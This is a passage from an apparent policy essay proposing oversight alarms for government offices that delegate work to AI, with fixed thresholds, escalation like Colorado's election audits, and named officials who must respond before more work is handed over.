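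The limits should be fixed amounts below each office's own baseline, because a ranking like the one suggested for Michigan's cities would miss a decline that affected every office equally. A missing result should count as past the limit, so that an office gains nothing by failing to report. Colorado's election audits escalate in a similar way, since auditors who find too many errors have to examine more ballots (CPR News, 2022).

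Accurate alarms are useless if nobody has to respond. Defense Daily reports that TSA inspectors found nine security vulnerabilities in covert tests and submitted them to a process set up in 2015 to fix such problems. By September 2018, the process had not formally resolved any of them. Each alarm in the panel should therefore have a named official who must publish a response by a deadline, and the office should hand no further work to AI until that response is published.
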